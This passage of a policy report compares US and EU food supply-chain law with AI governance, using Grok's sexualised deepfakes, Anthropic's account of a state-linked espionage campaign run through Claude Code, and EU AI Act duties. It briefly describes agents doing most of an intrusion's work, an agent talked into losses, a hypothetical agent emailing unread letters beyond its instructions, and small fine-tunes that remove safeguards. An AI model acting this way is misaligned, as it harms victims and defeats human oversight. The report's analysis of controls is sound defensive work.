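The hazard analysis had gone wrong earlier. In its privacy assessment, xAI foresaw that someone might make sexual images for blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It relied partly on limiting queries from people who had not logged in and on its ability to ban the accounts of those who had. These controls might have worked against a few offenders, but the assessment did not account for large numbers of users making deepfakes. xAI also did not assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account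 was only another way to reach existing features. But @Grok published its answers to everyone who could see the thread, which made the same model more dangerous there than in a private chat.

X's own risk reports had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports under European law. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

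Both companies told the Canadian investigators that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The FDA responded similarly when juice makers blamed the orchard. A company can remain responsible for controlling misuse even when the user is guilty of it.

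It is hard to tell how well the new safeguards work. X Corp. reported that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting number. That is a reduction of about 0.3 logs, while the juice rule requires five. AI Forensics, a non-profit group, found a larger change. People in minimal clothing appeared in over half of the images it sampled in late December and in close to 10% by mid-January. These figures are shares and do not show how many images people made without consent. For the standalone app, xAI could not provide a breakdown of the harmful images because it had no reliable way to produce one.

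DW reports that part of the January restriction applied only in countries where such images are illegal. That may satisfy each country's law, but a user elsewhere can still make such images of someone in a country that bans them.

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could prove their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. Dufresne has no power to issue orders (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom had the power to investigate the spread of images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone app (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, without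 a finding, and the European Commission's case was still pending in early December.

### The same misuse through other firms

Suppose a small photo-editing company with 50,000 users rents an image model from a host, and some of its users try to make the same kind of picture. The host handles every photograph and instruction, but they all arrive under the company's account, so the host can't tell whether a hundred abusive requests came from one person or a hundred. The company knows which user sent each request, and it gets the complaint when a victim recognises herself.

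The company can suspend the offender. The host can refuse individual images, but stronger action may mean cutting off all 50,000 users. A simple remedy is for the company to label each request with a code that represents the user without revealing a name. The host can then report that one code accounts for most of the abuse, and the company can act the same day.

If the company downloads an open-weight image model and runs it on its own machines, nobody else sees the requests, so the company has to install a filter and keep it working. Other businesses that the company depends on can still put pressure on it. In the most serious cases, for example, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms withdraw their services or internet providers block a site.

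A person can also run such a model at home without a deployer, in which case the next place to act is the platform where the picture appears. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Removing the picture limits the harm, but its maker may already have sent it to the victim's colleagues.

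| | Developer's own app | Separate firm with hosted access | Firm running open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the misuse | The developer sees the user, the request and the image | The firm sees the user and complaints; the host sees requests and images, perhaps without knowing who sent them | Only the firm, until the image spreads |
| Who can stop it | The developer | The firm can suspend a user; the host can refuse an image or cut off the firm | The firm, or a court or supplier that acts against it |
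| How fast | Before the image goes out, if a filter works; xAI took 11 to 17 days to block the requests | Before the image goes out, if either firm screens it; otherwise as long as they take to alert each other | Before the image goes out, if the firm keeps a filter running; otherwise perhaps never |

### A spying campaign that the host detected

Grok's images were easy to discover because many of them appeared in public. Espionage is meant to stay hidden, but in a 2025 case the model's host noticed it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

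The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. In the ten days after it detected the campaign, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

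The attackers had built their own system around Claude Code, so they were in effect both deployer and user. None of the six controls is useful when the deployer is the attacker. The attackers themselves approved the main steps of each attack, and human approval is a control only if the approver is independent of the person making the request.

Only the host was left to detect the misuse. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the group. A small firm reselling access to Claude might have seen only a fraction of that activity.

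The response still came after some of the break-ins. Anthropic gives no starting date for the campaign, so readers cannot work out how long detection took. Anthropic can also see only the use of its own models, and a banned group can move to another company's. It shared information with industry partners, which may help those companies recognise the group but would not help if the group switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

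### Refusing requests and suspending accounts

A single sexual image can ruin someone's life, so the photo company needs to check each request and refuse the bad ones. Breaking into a computer system usually takes many requests, so the host of a programming agent also needs to watch how each account behaves over time.

Suppose the photo company's 50,000 users each make 20 requests a day, and five of them make only abusive ones. That comes to 100 abusive requests out of a million each day. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 abusive requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. The company's staff can't read all the flagged requests, but the filter can refuse them automatically. About one abusive image a day will still get through, and some honest customers will be annoyed.

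The company can decide whom to suspend by counting flags per account. If the filter's errors fall at random, only about one innocent user in a thousand will get three or more flags in a day. Staff would then have around 55 accounts to review, of which five are abusive. Real errors are less random, since a swimwear shop, for example, would set off the filter constantly. A careful attacker would also spread requests over many accounts.

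User checks make it harder to open accounts for misuse. X presented its restriction of image tools to paying users as a way to hold abusers to account, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. A payment card may help the police find someone later, but it doesn't block the next harmful request. Engadget remarked that the restriction had merely made the problem a feature for paying users.

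### Why agents blur the boundary

In the cases discussed so far, a user asked for something harmful and the model supplied it. Misuse is harder to locate when the model acts as an agent, because it takes many steps and chooses them itself. Anthropic says the espionage campaign depended on a combination of three developments: a more capable model, the ability to work with little supervision, and access to software tools.

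A less dramatic case could arise in the hospital if the discharge software became an agent that can read records, write letters and email them. A doctor tells it to clear her backlog, and it sends forty summaries that nobody has read. She did not ask it to send unread letters, but doing so was an efficient way to clear the backlog, and the hospital had given it access to email. Without that access, the same model would have produced forty drafts from the same instruction.

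Agents can also give in to users who mean them no particular harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and staff talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did much better there, but when it ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Requiring a person to approve any sale below cost would probably have prevented most of this without changing the model.

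Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that the EU's AI Act assumes stable risks and clearly separated roles, and that both assumptions fit agents poorly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent may recruit other agents, some of them untrustworthy. The hospital's permissions therefore have to cover those agents too. If the hospital's agent may not send email, it should not be able to ask another agent to send it.

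Approval has to be selective. If the agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, a reviewer spends more than three hours a day on approvals and will soon stop reading what they approve. If the hospital requires approval only for the forty letters that leave the building each day, the job takes twenty minutes at that pace, so the reviewer has time to spend longer on each letter and read it properly.

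### Whether deployers can be expected to do this

The case for giving these controls to deployers is that they know the context. A swimwear shop may have signed consent from the people in its photographs when it asks an image tool to change the colour of a bikini. A host that sees only the photograph may be unable to distinguish this from someone altering a stranger's holiday picture, but the shop can produce the consent forms. The hospital likewise knows which clerk works on which ward.

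The argument against assigning these controls to deployers is that many lack the capacity to operate them. Reed and colleagues, who use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose, observe that such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers with only hosted access also can't inspect the model, and other firms in the supply chain may keep what they know about risks confidential. Khoo and colleagues try to make the work easier with a ready-made register that links each risk to recommended controls. A small company can use such a register, but it still needs staff who can respond to alarms at any hour.

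Grok is a difficult case for both positions, because xAI knew the context and had full access to the model but still failed to prevent misuse. Skill and access are of little use if a company doesn't spend money on the control. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

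For hosted models, the host could reasonably set strict defaults that any deployer can tighten. A deployer that wants to loosen one, as a swimwear shop might, would have to justify the change and say what it will do instead. A small photo company would then start with a working filter. Because the host builds that filter once for all its customers, it is also the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Open-weight models have no host to set defaults, so a company that lacks the skill to run a filter should rent a hosted model.

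### The five-part test and shared controls

The table applies the test to sexual images, agents' actions and long campaigns of misuse.

| Control | Reduces the hazard enough | No later step reliably can | Measurable limit | Timely correction | Survives later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User checks | No, a known user can still misuse the product | No, screening can refuse the request | Share of accounts tied to a verified person | No, they mainly help to trace a user afterwards | Only until someone shares or steals a login |
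| Screening each image | Only if trials against determined users confirm it | Yes, the user then has the image | Share of attack requests that get through | Yes, before the image goes out | Yes on a host's server, with retesting; with open weights, only while the firm keeps the filter on |
| Permissions for an agent's tools and data | Yes, for the actions they rule out | Yes, for actions that need no approval | Every action is on the permitted list | Yes, the software refuses the action | Only until someone adds a tool or another agent |
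| Human approval | Only if the approver is independent and reads the request | Yes, if the action is irreversible | Share of planted bad actions that approvers catch | Yes, before the action | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the action after approval |
| Account monitoring with suspension | For long campaigns, if detection is early; not for a single image | Often, because the victim may notice nothing | Time from first alert to suspension | Only if it is faster than the attack | Only until the user finds another account or model |
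| Incident reporting | No, the harm has already begun | No, it only prompts other controls | Time taken to notify the other firms | Too late for the first victim | Yes, if those firms change their controls |

For sexual images, the critical control point is screening each picture, and whoever runs the model's servers should be responsible for it. For agents, it is permissions combined with independent approval of irreversible actions, since neither covers everything alone. The deployer should set both. Monitoring with suspension is the best candidate for a control point against a long campaign, but only if the firm can show that it usually stops such a campaign before the damage is done, which Anthropic's account does not establish.

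Under hosted access, neither firm can operate all of these controls by itself:

| Shared control | Deployer's part | Host's or developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Image screening | Keeps consent records and asks for any exception | Runs the filter, sets the default and retests it after updates |
| Agent permissions | Decides which tools and records each job needs | Builds software that enforces the limits; discloses how the model behaves with tools |
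| Monitoring and suspension | Identifies the user, reads complaints and suspends the account | Looks for patterns across customers, warns the deployer and steps in if it does nothing |
| Incident reporting | Helps the victim and tells the host what happened | Warns other customers and corrects the model or filter |

The contract should also set deadlines for each firm to act. For example, the photo company might have an hour to suspend a user after the host's warning, and if it doesn't, the host blocks that user's code. The two firms should rehearse this with a test account, including on a weekend. A company that runs open weights must do the work in both columns, apart from any help the developer has published with the model.

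## How food law passes responsibility for a hazard from one firm to another

The photo company and its host can agree in a contract which of them suspends an abusive user, but they don't have to. Such a contract also binds only the firms that sign it. US food law requires firms to settle such questions. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act, a manufacturer can rely on its supplier or customer to control a hazard only under certain conditions.

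A cream-filled biscuit can involve both arrangements. Raw flour may carry *Salmonella*, but baking kills it, so the mill can leave that hazard to the biscuit maker. The milk powder in the filling is not baked, so the dairy has to make it safe and the biscuit maker has to check that the dairy has done so.

### When the supplier controls the hazard

The dairy's treatment is a supply-chain-applied control, meaning it happens before the buyer receives the ingredient. Subpart G of the 2015 preventive controls rule sets out what the buyer must then do. Sometimes the buyer has to rely on its supplier. The Packer's *Acting FDA Chief Urges Confidence in Lettuce* reports the FDA's warning that washing may not adequately control cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, so a salad company may need its growers to keep it out. A medical-software firm is in much the same position with a backdoor it can't find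 or remove.

Subpart G applies to companies that process an ingredient. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls for Human Food*, a draft guide to the rule, says that brokers, distributors and cold stores count as neither buyers nor suppliers under Subpart G. If the biscuit maker buys its milk powder through a broker, it still has to verify the dairy. The broker can do the checks, but the biscuit maker must review the results and document its review. A model hub that only stores files resembles the broker, so under the same rule a firm that downloads a model from it would still have to verify the developer.

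The biscuit maker has to put its programme in writing and approve the dairy before taking the first delivery. According to the rule's text in the eCFR, it must consider the hazard, who controls it, and the dairy's record. That record includes any FDA warning letters, earlier test and audit results, and how readily the dairy has corrected problems. The biscuit maker can then choose among several checks:

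- an onsite audit of the dairy
- sampling and testing of the milk powder
- a review of the dairy's food safety records
- another suitable check, chosen in light of the risk and the dairy's past performance.

The choice is narrower for the most serious hazards. eCFR's *Conducting supplier verification activities for raw materials and other ingredients* makes an onsite audit the default if exposure to the hazard has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm to health or death. The audit must happen before the buyer first uses the ingredient and at least once a year afterwards. The buyer can skip the audit, or audit less often, if it or someone acting for it determines in writing that other checks give adequate assurance. The supplier can't make that determination.

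eCFR's *Onsite audit* requires a qualified auditor to review the supplier's written plan for the hazard and how the supplier carries it out. A recent government inspection can replace the audit. This option depends on inspections taking place, and GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since fiscal year 2018.

The dairy can't audit itself for the biscuit maker, review its own records or decide which checks it must undergo. But it can test a particular batch and send the results, provided the biscuit maker reviews them, and it can pass on an audit by a qualified outside auditor. The rule bans financial conflicts of interest that influence the result, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the outcome, but the rule does not expressly stop the dairy from hiring the auditor.

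If these rules applied to AI, the medical-software firm could accept a developer's test results for a specific version of a model after reviewing them. The developer's report on its own safety practices would not count as verification.

Subpart G has some weak points. The biscuit maker doesn't have to validate its supply-chain programme, so it need not show in advance that its checks would expose a bad supplier. Subpart G also treats small suppliers more lightly. If a supplier sells less than about $1 million of food a year, the buyer can accept written assurances instead of doing the checks. At least every two years, the supplier states that it complies with food safety rules and either briefly describes its controls or declares that it meets state, local or other non-federal law. A sales threshold would work worse for AI, because a fine-tuner can give a model away to a million people without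 selling anything.

Confidentiality agreements can also make it hard for a firm to verify its supplier. A supermarket may audit a dairy and then hire a biscuit maker to produce the supermarket's own brand. The biscuit maker must verify the dairy, but the supermarket's contract with the dairy may bar the supermarket from sharing the audit. According to the FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Preventive Controls, Foreign Supplier Verification Programs* (2022), the agency first promised not to act against such contract manufacturers, under certain conditions, until November 2019. After the industry argued that new contracts could not solve every case, the FDA extended its promise until it had finished considering the matter. A software firm could have the same problem if a hospital group chose the model for it and held the only audit report under a confidentiality agreement.

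### Importers

Food importers have parallel duties under the Foreign Supplier Verification Programs rule. An importer must verify that its foreign supplier's processes protect public health to the same degree as the US rules for factories and farms. It must also verify that the food is not adulterated and that its label declares allergens properly. A biscuit maker that imports its own milk powder and documents these checks does not have to repeat them under Subpart G.

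The importer rule makes a company that the FDA can easily reach responsible for a factory abroad. For a foreign AI model, the nearest equivalent of the importer would be the first domestic company to offer the model to others. That company is easy to identify when a cloud provider hosts the model, but if thousands of people download the weights directly from a foreign website, each of them is in effect an importer.

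### When a later firm controls the hazard

The mill that sells raw flour relies on section 117.136 of the same rule, which lists five situations in which a manufacturer may leave out a control. The examples in the table, except for the coffee beans, are illustrations.

| Why the manufacturer may omit the control | What it must do | Food example | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could consume the food without a suitable control | Document the reason | Coffee beans | Hardly any, because a model answers prompts as soon as someone runs it |
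| A customer covered by the same rule will control the hazard | Disclose the hazard and get a yearly assurance that names the customer's procedures | A mill sells flour to a biscuit factory | A developer leaves the allergy check to a medical-software firm |
| A customer outside the rule will follow other food safety requirements | Disclose the hazard and get a yearly assurance that the customer follows those requirements | A mill sells flour to a restaurant | A developer supplies a hospital that follows its own clinical safety rules |
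| A firm beyond the customer will control the hazard | Disclose the hazard and get a yearly assurance that the customer will pass on the disclosure and sell only to firms that make a similar commitment | A mill sells flour to a wholesaler | A fine-tuner passes a modified model to a software firm |
| The manufacturer has a system that ensures control at a later step | Document the system and its operation | A mill supplies only bakeries that it runs itself | A host screens every answer before it reaches the user |

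The three situations that involve a customer's promise are called the customer provisions. The papers accompanying the flour must carry the words "not processed to control [identified hazard]", with *Salmonella* replacing the bracketed text. A general warning that flour can be unsafe would not name the hazard.

The biscuit maker's assurance must include an effective date, the printed names and signatures of authorised officials, and the procedures that will control the hazard. If it promises to bake all the flour and then puts some into raw cookie dough for ice cream, it has broken a specific promise. By signing, the biscuit maker accepts legal responsibility for acting consistently with the assurance and for documenting what it does.

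Either firm can end the assurance in writing, and responsibility returns to the mill from that date. The mill would then have to heat-treat its flour, find another lawful arrangement or stop selling to that customer. This prevents a gap in which each firm could claim that the other was responsible. But the provision does not specify what should happen to flour already in the biscuit maker's silo.

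### Why the FDA stopped enforcing the assurances

The promises multiply quickly when food passes through wholesalers. If every firm sells to *k* customers and the chain has *L* levels of customers, one product needs

*k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*L*

assurances a year. Suppose a mill sells to 20 wholesalers, each of which supplies 20 local distributors, and each of those supplies 20 restaurants. That makes 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 signed assurances, all of which expire within a year.

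In August 2016, before even large firms had to start collecting assurances, the FDA postponed the requirement for two years. In January 2018, it announced in its *Policy Regarding Certain Entities Subject to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice* that it would not enforce the requirement until it had completed a new rule. Companies had told the agency that a single distributor selling many products to restaurants, cafeterias and delicatessens might need hundreds or thousands of assurances. The FDA had already concluded that the requirement went well beyond the practice of even the largest facilities. The policy also covers the matching assurances for importers, produce farms and animal food.

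Disclosure is still mandatory, so the mill has to label its flour. The biscuit maker still has to analyse and control the hazards in its ingredients, whether or not it has promised the mill anything. Restaurants are also still subject to food safety law. Much of the protection therefore comes from duties the customer already has.

But without a signed assurance, the mill no longer gets confirmation that its customer bakes the flour, and the customer has not accepted responsibility in writing. There is also no agreement that would return responsibility to the mill if the agreement ended. The FDA postponed the assurances before they took effect and then declined to enforce them, so there is no period of normal enforcement that could show whether they prevent illness.

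The FDA later planned to abolish some of the assurances. It aimed to publish a proposal on manufacturers in November 2024 and one on importers in April 2025, according to *OMB releases Spring 2024 Unified Agenda of Regulatory Actions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm's *OMB Releases Spring 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory Actions* reports that the proposal on manufacturers was no longer on the agenda. *2026 Regulatory Agenda Released* (2026), by the law firm Keller and Heckman, mentions no such proposal among the FDA's plans that July.

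The assurance requirement was still in the eCFR in June 2026. The FDA tied its policy of not enforcing it to the completion of a new rule and confirmed the policy unchanged in 2022, so the requirement most likely remains unenforced. A manufacturer that reads only the regulation would misunderstand what the agency expects.

### Traceability in the European Union

European food law puts more weight on knowing where food came from and where it went. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, a food business must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplied, and give authorities this information on request. This is called the "one step back, one step forward" principle. The mill has to know which wholesalers bought its flour, but not which restaurants those wholesalers supplied. Shops don't have to record which consumers bought their products.

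These records do not transfer responsibility for a hazard. Each business must meet food safety requirements in the operations it controls, and nobody has to sign a yearly assurance for the mill. A delivery note already contains most of the information that traceability requires, so the records are much less of a burden than 8,420 assurances.

The weakness is that investigators need usable records from every firm to trace the food. If each firm has a 95% chance of keeping usable records, and failures are independent, investigators can trace a chain of five firms only about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Even complete records show only who handled the flour, not whether anyone baked it.

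The United States also requires many food firms to record their immediate suppliers and business customers, under a 2002 law. US law therefore differs from European law mainly in adding the disclosures and assurances. In 2011 Congress told the FDA to require more detailed records for certain foods often linked to outbreaks, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) explains. In 2025 the FDA proposed delaying compliance with the resulting rule by 30 months, to July 2028.

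Traceability matters most when a firm has to recall food. A US manufacturer's recall plan must include procedures for notifying its direct customers and checking that the recall is working. A flour mill, for example, can't do either without knowing who bought its flour.

### A disclosure and an assurance for the hospital

In the hospital example, the developer of the general model has no control for missing drug allergies and leaves this hazard to the medical-software firm. Its disclosure for a particular version of the model could read:

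> We have not trained or tested this version to keep drug allergies in clinical summaries. Anyone who uses it to write such summaries needs a separate control for this hazard.

The software firm could give this assurance in return, signed by a named official:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, we will compare every discharge summary with the patient's allergy list when the doctor signs it. We will hold back any summary that omits a listed allergy. We accept legal responsibility for doing this and will keep records of it. If either firm ends this assurance in writing, responsibility for the hazard returns to the developer on that date.

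The wording shows the developer exactly what the software firm will do. But the software firm promises to check only listed allergies, so neither company has agreed to catch one that is missing from the list. The software firm therefore needs a further assurance from the hospital that its staff will keep the list complete.

A year is also too long for a software assurance to last. A mill's flour in December is much like its flour in January, but a developer may replace its model several times in a year, and the software firm may rewrite its instructions every week. If either firm makes a change that could affect the check, the assurance should lapse until the software firm has tested the check again.

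The return of responsibility is harder to copy. A mill can start treating its own flour, but the developer can't run the allergy check because it doesn't have the patients' records. Under hosted access, the developer can still stop the software firm from using the model. Doing so immediately would leave the hospital without its summary software, so the contract should set a notice period during which the software firm keeps the check running. After that, the hospital would need another supplier, or its doctors would have to write the letters themselves.

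With those changes, the arrangement could work for a hosted model. The host knows its business customers and can require an assurance before allowing medical use. It might have thousands of customers, but only those working in medicine would need to promise an allergy check.

### A model with thousands of unknown downloaders

If the developer publishes the weights and 20,000 accounts download them in a year, disclosure still takes almost no effort, because the same text can go on the download page and inside the model's files. A fine-tuner can delete the text before publishing a modified version, though a hub could automatically copy it to any version whose uploader names the original model.

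Deciding what to disclose is harder. A miller has a fairly good idea of what people do with flour, but the developer of a general model can't foresee every use. A list of 300 hazards would be as easy to ignore as a vague warning that the model makes mistakes. The developer could group the hazards by use, so that a medical-software firm would see the ten that concern clinical summaries. The developer still couldn't disclose a backdoor it doesn't know about.

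The assurances work much less well, mainly because the developer would have little idea whether the names were real or whether anyone kept the promises, and a downloader can pass the weights to someone else without using the hub. The paperwork is a lesser problem. At ten minutes each, reading 20,000 downloaders' assurances would take about 3,300 hours, less than two full-time jobs, which a large developer could afford. But if 200 fine-tuners each published a version that attracted 500 downloads, those fine-tuners, many of whom may be hobbyists, would have to collect another 100,000 assurances.

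When a downloader ends its assurance, the developer also can't usefully take responsibility back, because it can't add a control to that copy or switch it off. Traceability would help only a little. The hub could notify the accounts that downloaded a faulty model, but it would have no record of who had received copies from them.

A label restricting the weights to research would not solve the problem. Subpart G exempts ingredients supplied for research or evaluation only if the quantity is small, none of it is sold to the public, and the recipient disposes of any left over. A downloaded model is never used up, and the copy supplied for research could also run a commercial product.

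The customer provisions could do harm if applied to deliberate misuse. A warning label on food helps because the buyer wants the food to be safe. A label stating that a developer has not controlled a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would show an intruder which model to choose, and the intruder would willingly sign a false assurance. The developer should therefore control this hazard before release rather than pass it on by disclosure.

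Accidental hazards such as missing allergies are easier to manage from the buyer's end of the chain. The developer may have 20,000 unknown downloaders, but the hospital has one supplier of discharge software, and that supplier should know which model it downloaded. Tracing one step back can therefore work where tracing one step forward fails, provided each firm has kept an honest record of the model's origin. Verification can also work in this direction, because each buyer has only a few suppliers to check. For open weights, Subpart G is a better pattern than the customer provisions. The hospital would verify the software firm's allergy check, and the software firm would test the model before using it, guided by the developer's disclosure.

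## How AI law divides duties among developers, fine-tuners and deployers

A US flour mill that relies on its customer to control *Salmonella* must name the hazard in the documents accompanying the flour. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, usually assigns duties by role rather than by hazard, so a firm must work out its role before it knows what it must control.

### The roles in the EU's AI Act

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model, from an AI system, the product that people use. In the hospital example, the developer sells a model and the medical-software firm sells a system. Both are "providers", firms that develop a model or system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition covers the hospital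 but excludes a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home.

| Role | Hospital example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Article 53) | Developer of the general model | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The same developer, if its model is among the most advanced | Also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
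| System provider | Medical-software firm | For a high-risk system: manage risks, test, document, design for human oversight and assess conformity before sale. For other systems: mainly transparency |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Hospital | For a high-risk system: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend use and report if it becomes dangerous |

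The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this presumption, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. Food-safety analysis likewise treats *Salmonella* as a hazard of raw milk even if the dairy has a pasteuriser.

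Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes education and justice, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. The list covers the triage of emergency patients but not letters to family doctors, so whether discharge software is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a medical device. A program that recommends doses is more likely to count than one that only drafts text for a doctor to sign.

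Under Article 25, a firm further along the chain takes over a system provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital started using the discharge software to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would no longer be the provider for that use, but would have to supply the necessary information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

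Under food law's customer provisions, a firm passes responsibility for a hazard to the next firm through a signed promise. Article 25 transfers duties automatically, so a missing signature can't leave them unassigned. But a hospital manager who finds a new use for AI software may not realise that this has made the hospital a provider.

A firm can also become responsible for a model it did not train. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU, but a software firm builds it into a product sold there, the European Commission treats the software firm as the model's provider. The authorities can easily reach this firm, as they can a food importer. But the firm may have no way to find out what the developer did, whereas a food importer may be able to inspect a foreign dairy.

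### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
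| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. If the discharge software is a medical device, the hospital will have no duties under Article 26 until August 2028, although medical-device law already applies to the software. If the software firm lawfully sells its product before that date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The product's instructions may change every week, so whether the firm keeps this exemption will depend largely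 on which changes count as significant.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *eu ai act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can already request documents from model providers, obtain access to models for evaluation, order providers to correct a problem, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a spokesman mentioned this power on 11 September in reply to a question about OpenAI's agents. A recall could work almost at once for a hosted model, but it could not reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

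So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue.

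The AI Office supervises models and most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other systems and their deployers. In the hospital example, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the software firm and the hospital. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be its point of contact, a step due in August 2025. An investigation into a missing allergy might therefore need both regulators, and the national one might not be ready.

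The software firm can complain to a regulator if the developer withholds information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which firms that build on a model can report its provider. A dairy's customer can refuse a delivery that arrives without papers, but a small software firm that depends on one developer may find it easier to report the developer than to refuse its model.

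### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

The Act recognises that a firm can fine-tune one model into another, but it does not specify when that firm becomes the new model's provider. The Commission's guidelines reserve this for changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, they use computation. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

*C*(modification) > *C*(original) / 3,

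where *C* is the number of operations used in training.

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 33,000 times as many as a fine-tune that uses 10^20.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the software firm fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 100,000 hospital letters of about 1,700 tokens each, it uses roughly 10^20 operations. It would need more than three billion such letters to cross the threshold.

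A modifier may not know how much computation the developer used and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. These fallback thresholds are usually stricter than the main rule. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^26, but one that doesn't has a limit 30 times lower. The software firm's fine-tune would still be far below all these thresholds.

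A firm that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

The Commission's use of computation is reasonable because a firm can estimate computation before training starts, but can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed limit would penalise firms that modify large models. The rule would cover a company that continued to train an open model on trillions of tokens to build a rival product. The original developer could hardly foresee the risks of such a model. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and expects more in future.

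But a small change can do a lot of harm. As few as a hundred harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards, and 6,000 flawed coding answers were enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. The threshold is nearly two million times higher. In these cases, the content of the data and its effect on the model matter, and counting operations doesn't measure them.

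Some modifications involve no training. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap enhancements, such as better prompting and the use of tools. Most of the enhancements studied improved a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The Commission's rule would treat a one-third increase in computation as a significant change, but it could fail to cover a set of tools with a much larger effect.

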